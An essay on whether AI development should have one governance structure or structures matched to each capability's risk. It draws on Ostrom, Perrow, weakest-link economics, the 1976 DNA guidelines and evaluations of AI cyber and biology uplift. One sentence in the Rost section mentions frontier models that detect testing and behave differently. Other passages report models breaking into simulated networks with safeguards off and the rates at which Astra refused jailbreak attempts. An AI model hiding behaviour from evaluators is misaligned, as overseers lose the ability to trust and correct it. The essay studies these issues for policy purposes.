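# Uniform or Problem-Specific Governance Structures for AI Development

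## The question and the three kinds of structure

AI governance covers the laws, standards, company policies and professional customs that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. One dispute in the field is whether a single arrangement should govern all AI development or whether the arrangement should vary with the danger of what a system can do. The dispute concerns the laboratories, states and research communities that develop and release AI, not how an ordinary company organises its own use of the technology.

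Two projects from the autumn of 2026 show what is at stake. In October CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, signed a statement of intent with the French company Mistral to build one model for analysing particle collisions, which CERN hopes the whole physics community will share. Six weeks earlier, OpenAI had announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its new model Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, later tested Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra on a hardened simulation of a company network, with the models' cyber protections switched off. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke in on every completed run.

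Can the same institutional design suit both the physics model and Astra? A stranger who obtained the physics model would have no obvious way to hurt anyone with it, while an unprotected copy of Astra would give them a system that is good at attacking computer networks.

### Models, weights and safeguards

The two systems differ in breadth as well as in danger. In *The myth of the monolith*, Kerry and Mishra (2025) distinguish "narrow" AI, which engineers build for a defined set of tasks, from general-purpose AI, which learns from broad data and produces flexible outputs. Their example of narrow AI is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting how proteins fold. A general-purpose model can do many unrelated tasks, both harmless and dangerous, with one set of trained parameters. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes both Astra models as general-purpose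 language models that can break into networks, among many other abilities.

The CERN model falls between the two categories. Duncombe (2026), in *CERN unveils plans for AI foundation model to tackle particle physics*, calls it a foundation model, meaning a very large model that learns from broad datasets and can then perform many different tasks. But all of its planned tasks are in collider physics, so for governance it is more like a narrow system. Its expected size also doesn't indicate how dangerous it is. CERN's AI lead told Duncombe that its complexity should match that of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

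A frontier model is a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time. GPT-3 was one in 2020 but no longer is. Any rule written for "frontier models" therefore needs a way to decide, year by year, which models count.

Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, its parameters or weights, which determine how it responds. Some developers keep the weights on their own computers and let customers send requests, while others publish them. CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare* explains that users download an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware. Publishing the weights reduces a company's control, because the company can turn down requests or close accounts when it runs the model itself but cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

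Safeguards are the measures that stop users from reaching a model's dangerous capabilities. OpenAI trains Astra to refuse harmful requests, runs classifiers (automatic filters that flag suspect activity) around it, and looks for abuse afterward. It also uses tiered access, which gives users different levels of access to the same model. Astra refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that OpenAI rates as higher risk, and at launch only a small group of testers was to have access for advanced cybersecurity work. None of these layers is complete. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get around the refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other layers have to catch the rest. AISI tested what the models can do with their cyber safeguards off, which is much more than a member of the public should be able to get from them.

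### Who builds, who uses, who makes the rules, who checks

Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, treats governance as broader than law, including voluntary standards, industry norms and the practices of individual companies. A governance structure, in this broad sense, determines who may build an AI system, who may use it, who makes the rules and who checks that people follow them.

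In an open structure, anyone may obtain, run and alter the system or its methods. In a federated structure, several independent bodies hold authority or resources under shared rules. In a tightly controlled structure, one authority, or a few authorised ones, decides who may build and use the system. In their pure forms the three answer the four questions like this:

| | Open | Federated | Tightly controlled |
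|---|---|---|---|
| Who may build? | Anyone with the means | The member bodies, together or separately | The authority, or developers it authorises |
| Who may use? | Anyone, for any purpose the licence and the law allow | Members, and outsiders on terms the members agree | People the authority admits |
| Who makes the rules? | Whoever writes the licence, plus the customs of the community | The members jointly | The authority |
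| Who checks? | Anyone who cares to look | The members, or an inspector they appoint | The authority, or an inspector it must answer to |

Tight control need not mean state control. OpenAI wrote the threshold that Astra crossed, led the assessment against it, and then judged its own safeguards good enough for release. The structure would also be tightly controlled if a government agency did all of that. Schiff accordingly lists private leadership versus shared control as a separate dimension from centralisation. He counts firms' expertise and access to internal information in favour of private leadership. Shared control could bring legitimacy and accountability, although he notes serious doubts about whether public participation is feasible or would be more than symbolic.

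A federated structure can also be based in one place. Several governments share authority over CERN, but Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* points out that it concentrates people, money and equipment at a single site, and that a treaty secures its funding. Researchers come from all over Europe and later return to their home institutions.

Real systems mix the answers, so a system can be open in one respect and closed in another. hpc-ch's *A language model built for the public good* previewed a model, built by a group of Swiss universities, with public code and weights and with training data that outsiders could examine and reproduce. A small group of institutions still decided what to build. An open-weight release without the data is less open, because people can run and modify the model but cannot see what went into it or rebuild it. OpenAI planned to offer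 Astra widely but keep its strongest cyber functions for a few users. OpenAI makes the rules itself, and a government institute has done some of the checking.

CERN wants to share the physics model, but Alliancy's *Le CERN et Mistral AI s'allient pour entraîner une IA* noted in October that the partners had yet to specify how they would share the model, its parameters and the research results. Sharing could make use of the model open, if they publish the weights for anyone to download, or federated, if they grant access only to member institutes.

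### Two meanings of "one size fits all"

People who argue about uniform governance often mean different things by it. It can mean *the same structure for everything*, such as publishing the weights of every model or requiring every developer to hold a licence. It can also mean *the same procedure for everything*, in which one body or one rulebook assesses each capability by common criteria and may then assign different structures to different results.

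The European Union's AI Act is uniform mainly in the second sense. *Governing AI With Intelligence*, in Issues in Science and Technology, classes it as a "horizontal" law, meaning that it applies to a wide range of AI systems, with stricter requirements at higher levels of risk. A company policy can work the same way. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal rulebook for dangerous capabilities, sets common thresholds for its models. For Astra, this led to a planned general release with tighter restrictions on advanced cyber work.

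Much of the disagreement depends on which meaning the speaker has in mind. Someone who wants one AI law and someone who wants structures to fit risks may want the same thing. Only someone who wants one structure regardless of what the assessment finds opposes matching structures to risks.

The matched approach also needs some uniformity. Someone has to decide which structure governs each capability, and if a system could fall under two regimes, its developer will look for the more lenient one. A common procedure for making these decisions prevents this, but whoever runs it has some power over all AI development. A critic of central authority could reasonably question whether that power would stay limited.

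Variation between countries or between sectors is easy to mistake for matching. *Governing AI With Intelligence* predicts that no universal formula for AI governance will emerge any time soon, and its reasons concern countries' politics, existing laws and rivalries. That prediction would hold even if every state imposed a single structure on all the AI within its borders. Schiff contrasts the EU's law with the American preference for sector-specific governance, under which different regulators may oversee a hospital's system and a bank's system. Sector rules depend on the use someone has chosen for a system, whereas matching by capability depends on what the system could do in anyone's hands, so it can apply before release, when no one has chosen a use.

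### The argument for matching

Supporters of the matched approach think the governance structure should depend on each capability's risk profile, meaning the features that bear on how to govern it, such as how severe the harm could be, whether anyone could reverse it, and who could cause it. They do not always spell out their reasoning, but their case needs at least four premises.

Premise 1: Governance structures perform differently on different problems.

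Premise 2: AI capabilities differ in risk.

Premise 3: Institutions can govern those capabilities separately.

Premise 4: Institutions can judge the risks in time to act on the judgement.

Conclusion: Institutions should choose the structure for each capability according to its risk profile.

The first premise is that no structure is best everywhere. Schiff's summary of earlier research gives it some initial support. Central institutions can lower costs and coordinate better, while decentralised ones may be harder to capture, less prone to fail all at once and quicker to respond to particular needs. These trade-offs are theoretical, however, and do not establish how well any structure would govern AI.

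The second premise looks the safest of the four. Kerry and Mishra argue that a system for protein folding or spatial reasoning poses very different risks from one that generates text, and needs different testing. But premises 1 and 2 support matching structures to capabilities only if structures differ in how well they handle the features that make some capabilities more dangerous. If open communities outperformed central agencies only in speed of invention, and AI capabilities differed only in how much damage they could do, both premises would be true but would give no reason to match structures to capabilities.

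General-purpose models challenge the third premise. Kerry and Mishra compare separate systems, which an institution can clearly treat differently. It is much less clear that an institution can restrict one ability of a model while leaving the rest open. Kerry and Mishra stress the variety of specialised models, but they also report that generative tools are taking over work that specialised systems used to do, including facial recognition, medical imaging and fraud detection. The more abilities developers put into one model, the more the premise depends on safeguards and tiered access. OpenAI warns that Astra's safeguards may sometimes interrupt legitimate tasks with no apparent link to cybersecurity, so the separation is imperfect even for a company that holds the weights.

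The fourth premise is that even an accurate judgement is of little use if it arrives after release. Schiff recalls that many EU officials and others who had worked on AI for years were largely unprepared for the sudden popularity of generative AI in late 2022. Testers face the same difficulty. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that AISI took five months to design, build and secure its hardest test network, which was then solved on first use.

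The first two premises give a reason to want different structures, and the last two make the plan workable. A critic who rejects either of the last two can accept everything else and still prefer one structure for all AI, because an unworkable plan is no improvement on a crude but workable rule. Several structures also need several sets of rules, staff and inspectors, and constant decisions about borderline cases, so even if all four premises hold, the benefits of matching structures to problems must outweigh the added complexity.

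Uniform governance can take three forms. Supporters of openness would let anyone obtain, run and alter every AI system, because they trust wide access and public scrutiny more than any gatekeeper. Supporters of shared control would have several institutions or states jointly govern all AI development, so that no company or country controls it alone. Supporters of strict control would let one authority, or a few authorised ones, decide who may build and use any advanced system, because they think one bad release could do more harm than others could repair.

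Specific proposals often stop short of these positions. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* proposes a well-funded European research initiative for trustworthy AI, and someone could support it without wanting every other developer to join. CNA reported that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, criticised companies that keep the advantages of frontier models to themselves, but this criticism does not commit him to publishing everything.

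## Why an institution might have to fit its problem

The first premise in the argument for matching is that governance structures perform differently on different problems. This idea is older than AI, and political scientists, sociologists and economists each arrived at a version of it while studying fisheries, nuclear plants and flood defences. An AI safety textbook from CeSIA, a French organisation, uses the term "institutional fit" for the related question of whether existing regulators, which were designed for narrower technologies, have the reach, competence and authority to govern frontier AI.

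Matching institutions to problems is worthwhile only if strict control works better for some problems and openness for others, by enough to justify running both. Variation in performance isn't enough. If strict control worked very well for dangerous systems and fairly well for harmless ones, while openness did worse on both, results would differ from problem to problem, but strict control would still be the right choice everywhere.

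### Ostrom's case against panaceas

*Going beyond panaceas* (Ostrom, Janssen and Anderies, 2007) warns against applying a single type of governance system, such as government ownership, privatisation or community property, to every environmental problem. It calls a blueprint used in this way a panacea. Elinor Ostrom had by then spent decades studying how people manage shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems, and she later received a Nobel prize in economics for this work.

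The best-known argument for a panacea is Garrett Hardin's "tragedy of the commons" of 1968. Herders share an open pasture, and each gains immediately from adding an animal, while the damage from overgrazing comes later, so they ruin the pasture. In *A diagnostic approach for going beyond panaceas*, Ostrom (2007) identifies five assumptions in this story: the resource is a pasture, nobody governs it, the animals have identifiable owners who can sell them for cash, there are enough herders to damage the land, and each herder decides alone, based on short-term gain.

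Under those assumptions Hardin was right. Volunteers in laboratory experiments overharvest a shared resource when they decide independently and anonymously. But when they can talk face to face between rounds, they come close to the best collective result, although game theory predicts that talking will make no difference.

Two fisheries on the coast of Maine show the same contrast outside the laboratory. In the 1870s the state made it illegal to harvest egg-bearing lobsters, but many fishers scrubbed the eggs off and sold them. The state later began buying egg-bearing females from the owners of lobster pounds and punching a hole in their tails, so that wardens could prosecute anyone who sold a marked lobster. In 1948 it replaced the hole with a V-shaped notch, which lasts through two or three molts. Fishers then began notching egg-bearing lobsters themselves and refusing to sell any that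 others had notched. They enforced the custom by destroying the traps of people who broke it. After a crash in the 1920s and 1930s the stock recovered, and sales reached $186.1 million in 2000.

Ostrom attributes the recovery to several facts about lobsters and fishers. A lobster survives being thrown back, most lobsters stay near the harbour where fishers first caught them, and the notch is easy to see. The fishers had lived in the same harbours for generations and knew one another. Local people were also free to make rules for the green sea urchins off the same shore, but the urchin crews of the 1980s came from elsewhere and shared no customs about how much to take. They stripped the stock for export before local officials took much notice.

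Local rule-making therefore succeeded in one fishery and failed in the other. A full reversal would also require another structure to have done better than local rules on the urchins. The marine researchers Ostrom relies on recommend combining institutions, from local to international, for such roving fleets, but she describes no urchin fishery that such a combination saved.

She offers a method of diagnosis instead of a panacea. The analyst starts with a specific question and describes the resource system (the fishery), the resource units (the lobsters), the users and the governance system, then adds their interactions, the outcomes, the political and economic setting, and the neighbouring ecosystems. These eight headings divide into about fifty narrower variables at the next level, and the analyst goes deeper only where a broader variable seems to matter. Mobility, for example, is one of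 the variables under resource units. A crew has more reason to throw back a lobster that is likely to stay nearby, where the crew may catch it again, than a fish bound for distant waters, where others may catch it.

The method lists things for an analyst to examine but gives no rule for using the findings to choose a structure. Ostrom hoped it would let future diagnosticians match structures to problems, and said it needed further development. The evidence was also patchy. A review of forest management could use only 31 of 110 case studies, and her colleagues at Indiana University screened 450 documents to find 47 irrigation systems with reliable enough data.

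Supporters of a single structure for everything could also draw on Elinor Ostrom's work. In a 2012 passage that Inkstain's *Elinor Ostrom on mistrusting easy answers* reproduces, she writes that successful resource institutions differ substantially in their details but are usually adaptive and multilevel. Supporters could read this as a case for using one general design, the polycentric one with many centres of authority, and varying only the details.

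Her advice to experiment is harder to apply to AI. The Maine fishers had decades to try out rules, and they lost some lobsters with each mistake. A laboratory that publishes the weights of a dangerous model can't take them back if the experiment goes badly.

### Perrow's grid

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow examined technologies in which a single mistake can be a catastrophe. He developed his theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and sorted technologies along two dimensions.

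The first is how the parts of a system interact. In a system with linear, or simple, interactions, one step follows another in an expected and visible order. In a complex one, parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't immediately see. The second dimension is coupling. In a tightly coupled system, the process can't wait, the order of steps is fixed, and there is little slack. In a loosely coupled one, people can stop, improvise or substitute one thing for another. Each combination calls for a different distribution of authority:

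| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport: centralise | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, recombinant DNA: centralise and decentralise at once |
| **Loose coupling** | Most manufacturing, post offices: either will do | Universities, research firms: decentralise |

The matched approach depends on the right structure for one problem being wrong for another. The grid includes such a case, since a railway should centralise and a university shouldn't. In another cell the choice hardly matters, so tradition and the preferences of those in charge can decide it.

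The top-right cell is the difficult one because it combines tight coupling with complex interactions. When coupling is tight, a fault spreads quickly and each operator's action limits what the others can do, so everyone has to follow a central plan immediately. When interactions are complex, the fault is probably one the planners never imagined, so the person nearest to it needs the freedom to investigate and depart from the plan. A plant manager can't insist on instant obedience and encourage independent judgement in the same emergency. A *Book Review* of Perrow's work concludes that nobody can readily reconcile these two requirements.

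More safeguards may not help. Perrow argues that they add complexity and can create new kinds of accident. His publisher cites Chernobyl, where a test of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. Perrow would have abandoned nuclear power and nuclear weapons, restricted recombinant DNA research, and tried to improve most other risky technologies. On this view, some technologies may have no governance structure that fits them. But a technology's place on the grid can change. Perrow thought that better organisation and equipment had made air traffic control less complex and less tightly coupled.

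In *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991), Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini argued that the contradiction can be solved. They belonged to a group of researchers who studied "high-reliability organisations", which run hazardous operations for years with very few serious failures. Their cases were American air traffic control, a large electricity company and the Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers.

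La Porte and Consolini found that these organisations change their authority structure with the pace of work, so a carrier can shift from centralised to decentralised authority from one hour to the next. In quiet periods they are ordinary bureaucracies, with ranks and written procedures. When the pace rises, authority moves to whoever has the relevant skill, and officers defer to juniors who know the equipment. In certain emergencies, everyone takes up a role they have rehearsed many times.

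If they are right, a single organisation can contain several structures and switch between them, so fitting an institution to its problem need not mean a fixed structure for each problem. That would support the case for one institution for all AI. But carriers land aircraft thousands of times a year, with generous budgets and crews who train constantly. Scott Sagan, in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), applied both theories to American nuclear weapons, where one might expect the same discipline, and found a series of near-accidents that fitted Perrow's account better.

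*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* criticises both schools and proposes a systems approach to safety instead. It credits Perrow with recognising the difficulties but finds him needlessly pessimistic about dealing with them.

Both schools were writing about how to run a plant or a ship, so applying their work to whether outsiders may build a similar one takes an extra argument. Coupling also depends partly on use. A language model that drafts letters for a person to check is loosely coupled to the world, but the same model can be tightly coupled if it controls equipment without a pause for review. Perrow's grid is therefore easier to apply to deployments than to capabilities.

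### Best efforts and weakest links

Economists arrived at institutional fit by studying how individual contributions to a public good combine. In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), Jack Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying island where each citizen owns a wedge of land and builds the sea wall along its edge. A flood comes in over the lowest stretch, so the least diligent builder determines how safe everyone is. He contrasted this with a missile defence in which one successful shot protects the whole population, so protection depends on the best battery. Economists usually study a third case, in which the amount of the good depends on the sum of everyone's contributions.

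In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), Scott Barrett applied the distinction to international problems. One capable country could deflect an asteroid for everyone. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions depends on the combined effort of all countries. Eradicating smallpox required every country to succeed, because the disease could spread again from the last country that had it.

Suppose three developers put 9, 5 and 1 units of effort into a shared goal, and a funder can pay for 3 more units:

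| | Best effort counts | Sum counts | Weakest counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now (9, 5, 1) | 9 | 15 | 1 |
| Money goes to the strongest (12, 5, 1) | 12 | 18 | 1 |
| Money goes to the weakest (9, 5, 4) | 9 | 18 | 4 |

Giving the money to the strongest developer is the best policy in one column and useless in another.

Publishing a safety method is close to a best-effort problem. If one laboratory finds a reliable way to detect hidden behaviour in a model and publishes it, every other laboratory can use it, and failed attempts elsewhere do no harm. An open structure suits this well because more people can try and everyone gets the result. Incident reports are closer to a sum, since each one adds to what developers know.

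Containing a dangerous model is close to a weakest-link problem. If ten laboratories hold copies and each has a 98% chance of keeping its copy secure for a year, the chance that all ten succeed is about 82%, assuming that their failures are independent. If one of the ten has only a 50% chance, the figure drops to about 42%, and perfect security at the other nine would raise it only to 50%. The remedy is to have fewer holders or to bind all of them to an enforced standard, neither of which is possible under an open structure.

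Openness gives more people a chance to make a discovery or cause a leak, so it can help with one kind of problem and hurt with another. This follows from the problems themselves and doesn't need a field study to establish it. Real problems, however, rarely belong to only one type. A published safety method protects people only where developers adopt it, so discovering the method is a best-effort problem, while adopting it may be a weakest-link problem. A single project may need openness at one stage and enforcement at the next.

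Hirshleifer's other result is that, when nobody compels them to contribute, people free-ride less in the weakest-link case than in the best-effort case. On the island, a citizen who skimps lowers the protection of his own house, so he has a reason to match his neighbours. In the best-effort case, everyone hopes that someone else will provide the good, so it may never appear. Glenn Harrison and Hirshleifer tested this in 1989 with volunteers playing for money and found much more free-riding in the best-effort games. Openness alone may therefore produce too few safety methods, and somebody may have to fund them.

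Developers might not contain their models voluntarily. The island's citizens had a reason to keep up with one another because they all wanted to stay dry, but a developer who saves money on security and expects strangers to suffer most of the damage has no such reason.

### The recombinant DNA guidelines of 1976

American biologists have tried to fit rules to risks within one fast-moving field. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow it in bacteria, and some worried that a modified bacterium might escape and cause disease. At the 1975 Asilomar conference, scientists agreed to match containment to risk and to postpone the most dangerous experiments. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned those principles into detailed guidelines.

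The guidelines graded containment in two ways. Physical containment ran from P1, an ordinary laboratory with careful habits, to P4, a sealed facility with airlocks and showers. Biological containment concerned the host, usually a laboratory strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. EK1 was the standard strain. EK2 was a weakened strain in which no more than one cell in 100 million could maintain the inserted DNA outside laboratory conditions. An EK2 strain qualified as EK3 once tests in animals or people had confirmed its weakness.

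An experiment's level depended mainly on where the DNA came from. The drafters assumed that DNA from a close relative of humans was more likely to carry something harmful to humans, such as a hidden virus. For random fragments of primate DNA they required P3 with EK3, or P4 with EK2, so a scientist could use either a more secure laboratory or a bacterium less able to survive outside it. Fragments from other mammals needed P3 with EK2, and those from cold-blooded vertebrates needed P2 with EK2. Anyone who had purified and characterised the DNA could work at a lower level, because its contents were less uncertain.

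The guidelines banned some experiments outright. Scientists could not clone DNA from the most dangerous disease agents or genes for potent toxins such as botulinum, make plant diseases more virulent, or release modified organisms into the environment. They also could not give microbes resistance to a useful drug if the microbes did not acquire it naturally. The guidelines also banned cultures of more than 10 litres if the DNA was known to make a harmful product, although NIH could approve exceptions that promised a direct benefit to society.

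The researcher proposed the level, a university committee certified the facilities, and NIH's reviewers checked the assessment before awarding a grant. The penalty for breaking the rules was loss of funding, so it applied only to those NIH funded. Other federal agencies adopted the guidelines for their own grants, but compliance was voluntary for private companies, and bills in Congress to cover everyone failed. In 1977, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the guidelines binding on all laboratories there.

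This was a bad fit for a weakest-link danger. Whether the rules applied depended on the source of funding, but an escaped bacterium would have been just as harmful if it had come from a company's laboratory.

NIH relaxed the rules as evidence arrived. Specialists who met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 concluded that inserting foreign DNA was very unlikely to turn the laboratory strain of *E. coli* into an epidemic disease. Other researchers, working under P4 conditions, put the DNA of a mouse virus into *E. coli* and found that it was far less infectious to mice in that form than as the virus itself. Revisions that took effect in 1979 exempted several classes of experiment and lowered the required containment level for many others. In 1980 NIH moved most work with the weakened and standard *E. coli* strains to the lowest level, and in 1982 it replaced the remaining prohibitions with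 a requirement for advance approval.

Supporters of the matched approach have good reason to like this history, which has also inspired proposals for AI hazard levels. But the differences were mostly in containment. The same funder wrote the rules for P1 and P4 experiments, and the same kinds of committee checked both. In the previous section's terms, this was one procedure for everything with graded requirements, which is a more modest form of matching than having open, federated and tightly controlled structures side by side.

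The good outcome is also weak evidence that the rules fit the problem. Evidence from the late 1970s suggested that most of the experiments had never been very dangerous, so laxer rules might have ended just as well. The episode does support the value of being able to revise a judgement. NIH started with strict rules and loosened them as test results came in, which it could do because nobody had to recall anything.

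### Two recent versions for AI

Kirti Prakash and Ian van der Linde, computer scientists at Anglia Ruskin University, use Asilomar as their central precedent in a paper in the journal *AI and Ethics*. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists release new 'four as' framework to tackle key ethical challenges*, they propose replacing the debate about slowing AI down with four separate questions, each assigned to a different party. Developers are responsible for action, which is whether people can control what a system does. Regulators decide access, or who may use a dangerous capability. The institution that deploys a system decides authority, or which decisions people may hand over to the system. Governments decide allocation, or who gets the benefits, burdens and power.

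Prakash and van der Linde separate the four problems with an "independence test", which asks whether fully solving one would make the others disappear. In their example, an AI agent for cyber operations passes containment tests and its operators can reliably interrupt it, which solves the Action problem. The Access problem remains because criminals might still obtain the agent, and the Authority problem remains because the agent could act on critical infrastructure.

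They call an intervention aimed at the wrong question a governance mismatch, and they see one in the White House accord that American AI companies signed in September 2026. In their reading, the accord's internal controls and outside evaluation are almost entirely about Action. They also warn that solving one problem can worsen another. For example, restricting access to a powerful model reduces misuse but concentrates power.

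The framework assigns institutions to questions, which is a different kind of matching from the one in the four premises. A single capability can raise all four questions at once, so the cyber agent would need four kinds of governance together. The independence test shows that the problems are distinct, but not that four separate enforcers would do better than one agency with four departments. The Brighter Side of News notes that no institution has tried the framework.

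*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rated six existing governance arrangements on six dimensions, including legitimacy, accountability, resilience and the power to correct or halt a system. It rated frontier laboratories' voluntary commitments "strained" or "failing" on all six dimensions. AISI received such ratings on four, the EU's AI Act and the oversight of sentencing software in American courts on three each, and the US Food and Drug Administration's regulation of medical AI on only one. International nuclear inspections, which people often propose as a model for AI, were rated strained on two.

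A remedy that works on one problem can fail on another. The software used in sentencing is a simple statistical model that its maker keeps secret, so a court could restore oversight by forcing disclosure. Disclosure does much less for a frontier model that detects when it is being tested and behaves differently. Similarly, nuclear inspection works because inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes. AI evaluators can show that a model has a capability but can't prove that it lacks one, so an "IAEA for AI", named after the nuclear inspectorate, could copy the institution without the measurements it depends on.

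### Whether fit caused the success

Rost gives the Food and Drug Administration good ratings, but he doesn't claim that an agency fitted to one sector beats a broad law like the EU's. The agency has regulated since 1906 and can order recalls, while much of the machinery for the EU law was still unfinished when he rated it. He finds that an institution's age explains his ratings about as well as the capability of the AI it oversees, and six cases are too few to separate the two explanations. He was also the only rater, using a framework he devised himself.

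The older studies have a similar problem. Maine's lobster fishers knew and trusted one another, which could have produced both their good rules and their restraint in fishing. Ostrom notes that fishers without local roots, leaders and customs have overharvested lobsters elsewhere. The lobster's biology alone therefore probably doesn't explain Maine's success, but the evidence is equally consistent with close communities managing most things well.

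The idea of fit also risks circular reasoning, because an observer of a healthy fishery can always find some way in which its rules suit it. Perrow avoided this by placing technologies on his grid in advance, but his prediction proved hard to test. In The Montreal Review's *Normal Accidents*, he recalls anticipating a major nuclear disaster within a decade of 1984 and counts two in the next three decades, Chernobyl and Fukushima. He then says that neither was a normal accident, because a normal accident happens even though everyone tries very hard to be safe. Nuclear power did have major disasters, but by his own account the mechanism in his theory did not cause them.

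The laboratory games come closest to a proper test. Harrison and Hirshleifer changed only how contributions combined, and the players' behaviour changed with it. That is good evidence that a problem's structure affects how well voluntary action works, at least among a few volunteers with small sums at stake. Nobody has run a comparable test on institutions that govern AI.

The theories are more reliable for ruling out a structure for a given danger than for choosing the best of those that remain. We can see without a controlled comparison that a voluntary pledge won't contain a model if someone who has the model ignores the pledge, or that mandatory disclosure won't reveal what a model does only when no one is testing it.

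## What makes one capability riskier than another

The second premise in the argument for matching is that AI capabilities differ in risk. Few people would deny that some capabilities are more dangerous than others, but the argument holds only if they are dangerous in different ways.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, such as effects on the labour market. These categories describe how harm comes about, but choosing a governance structure requires a fuller risk profile.

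### The parts of a risk profile

*Severity* is how much damage a capability could do in a bad but plausible case. It affects how much money and benefit a society should be willing to give up to control the capability, but it doesn't determine who should control it.

*Reversibility* is whether anyone can undo the harm. If someone can, a governance structure may rely on catching problems and compensating victims. Otherwise, it has to prevent the first occurrence. A harm can be reversible even when the model release that led to it is not. For example, a company can restore its files after an attack, but the attacker still has the downloaded model.

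*The number of people who could cause the harm* depends on the skill, money and equipment required. A capability that removes the need for the scarcest of these is harder to govern, because an inspector can visit ten laboratories but can't watch ten million users.

*The balance between attackers and defenders* matters because some capabilities help both. Restricting such a capability sacrifices some safety as well as convenience, since defenders lose it too.

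*Marginal risk* is the risk a system adds to what people could already do without it. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 people who attempt some harmful act succeed with search engines and textbooks, and 25 succeed when they also have a certain model. The model adds 5 successes per 1,000 people. Marginal risk depends on the baseline, so a new model may add a lot of risk compared with a search engine but little compared with models anyone can already download. AISI found that the best open-weight model it had tested was only four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks.

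Marginal risk can also mislead when many developers use it. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 attempts succeed at first, and each of ten releases adds 5 more. The tenth developer can truthfully say that its model changed little, although the total has risen to 70.

The last part of the profile is *whether harm can occur before release*. Some capabilities endanger the public only when outsiders obtain them, but others can do damage while the developer is still training or testing the model. Requiring a licence to sell or publish a model does not address harm that occurs before release.

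### Cyber attack

AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones" to test whether a model can carry out an entire attack. The attack has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, was the first to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

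In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model finished in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, a rise from three to six could be luck. But the newer version was also the first model to complete a second network, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

Both networks were easier targets than many real ones. The models started with access to the network, nobody defended it, and they faced no penalty for setting off alarms. In April AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems, but said it could not be sure about well-defended ones. The Astra models' later success on AISI's hardened network removes some of that doubt.

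The ability is also growing quickly. AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks models can complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded that trend, although AISI could not tell whether a faster one had begun. *The AI Security Landscape*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, presents today's cyber capabilities as the continuation of a long-standing trend rather than a sudden jump. The difference matters little for governance, because a risk profile written a year ago is out of date at either pace.

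Cyber capabilities are unusually useful to defenders. A network's owner can use the same search for flaws that a criminal would use to break in, and repair the flaws first. AISI notes that defenders have reported significant advances in finding vulnerabilities with recent models. An authority that withheld a strong model from everyone would therefore keep it from defenders too, including the people who maintain hospital software.

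However, defenders benefit only if they act on what they find. When a software maker publishes a patch, attackers can study it to learn what was wrong, and any organisation that hasn't installed it becomes easier to attack. This is a reason to give defenders a head start, perhaps through tiered access, rather than release the model to everyone at once or keep it from everyone.

Victims can undo the damage from some attacks but not from others. A company can rebuild its computers from backups, but it can't make stolen records secret again, and an attack on a hospital or a power grid could kill people.

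### Biological weapons

A biological attack is harder to reverse than a cyber attack because nobody can recall a disease once it spreads from person to person. For most people, the obstacle to a biological attack has been practical skill. Instructions for much laboratory work are public, but carrying them out takes experience. The marginal risk of a language model therefore depends on how much of that experience it can replace.

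Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. In the summer of 2025, participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to work on five tasks that together model how to produce a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Participants received goals but no protocols, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

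Both groups had the internet, so the difference between them measures what the models added. The models had no detectable effect on the main outcome, completing the three core tasks. Of the 77 people with models, 4 succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%).

Other results were more favourable to the models. In the model group, 68.8% of people succeeded in keeping human cells alive, compared with 55.3% in the internet group. This difference fell just short of statistical significance, but it was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions. The model group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

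Nine successes are too few to support firm conclusions. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to language models multiplied the chance of completing the core tasks by 1.32, with a plausible range of 0.69 to 2.35. The models might therefore have made success about a third less likely or more than twice as likely.

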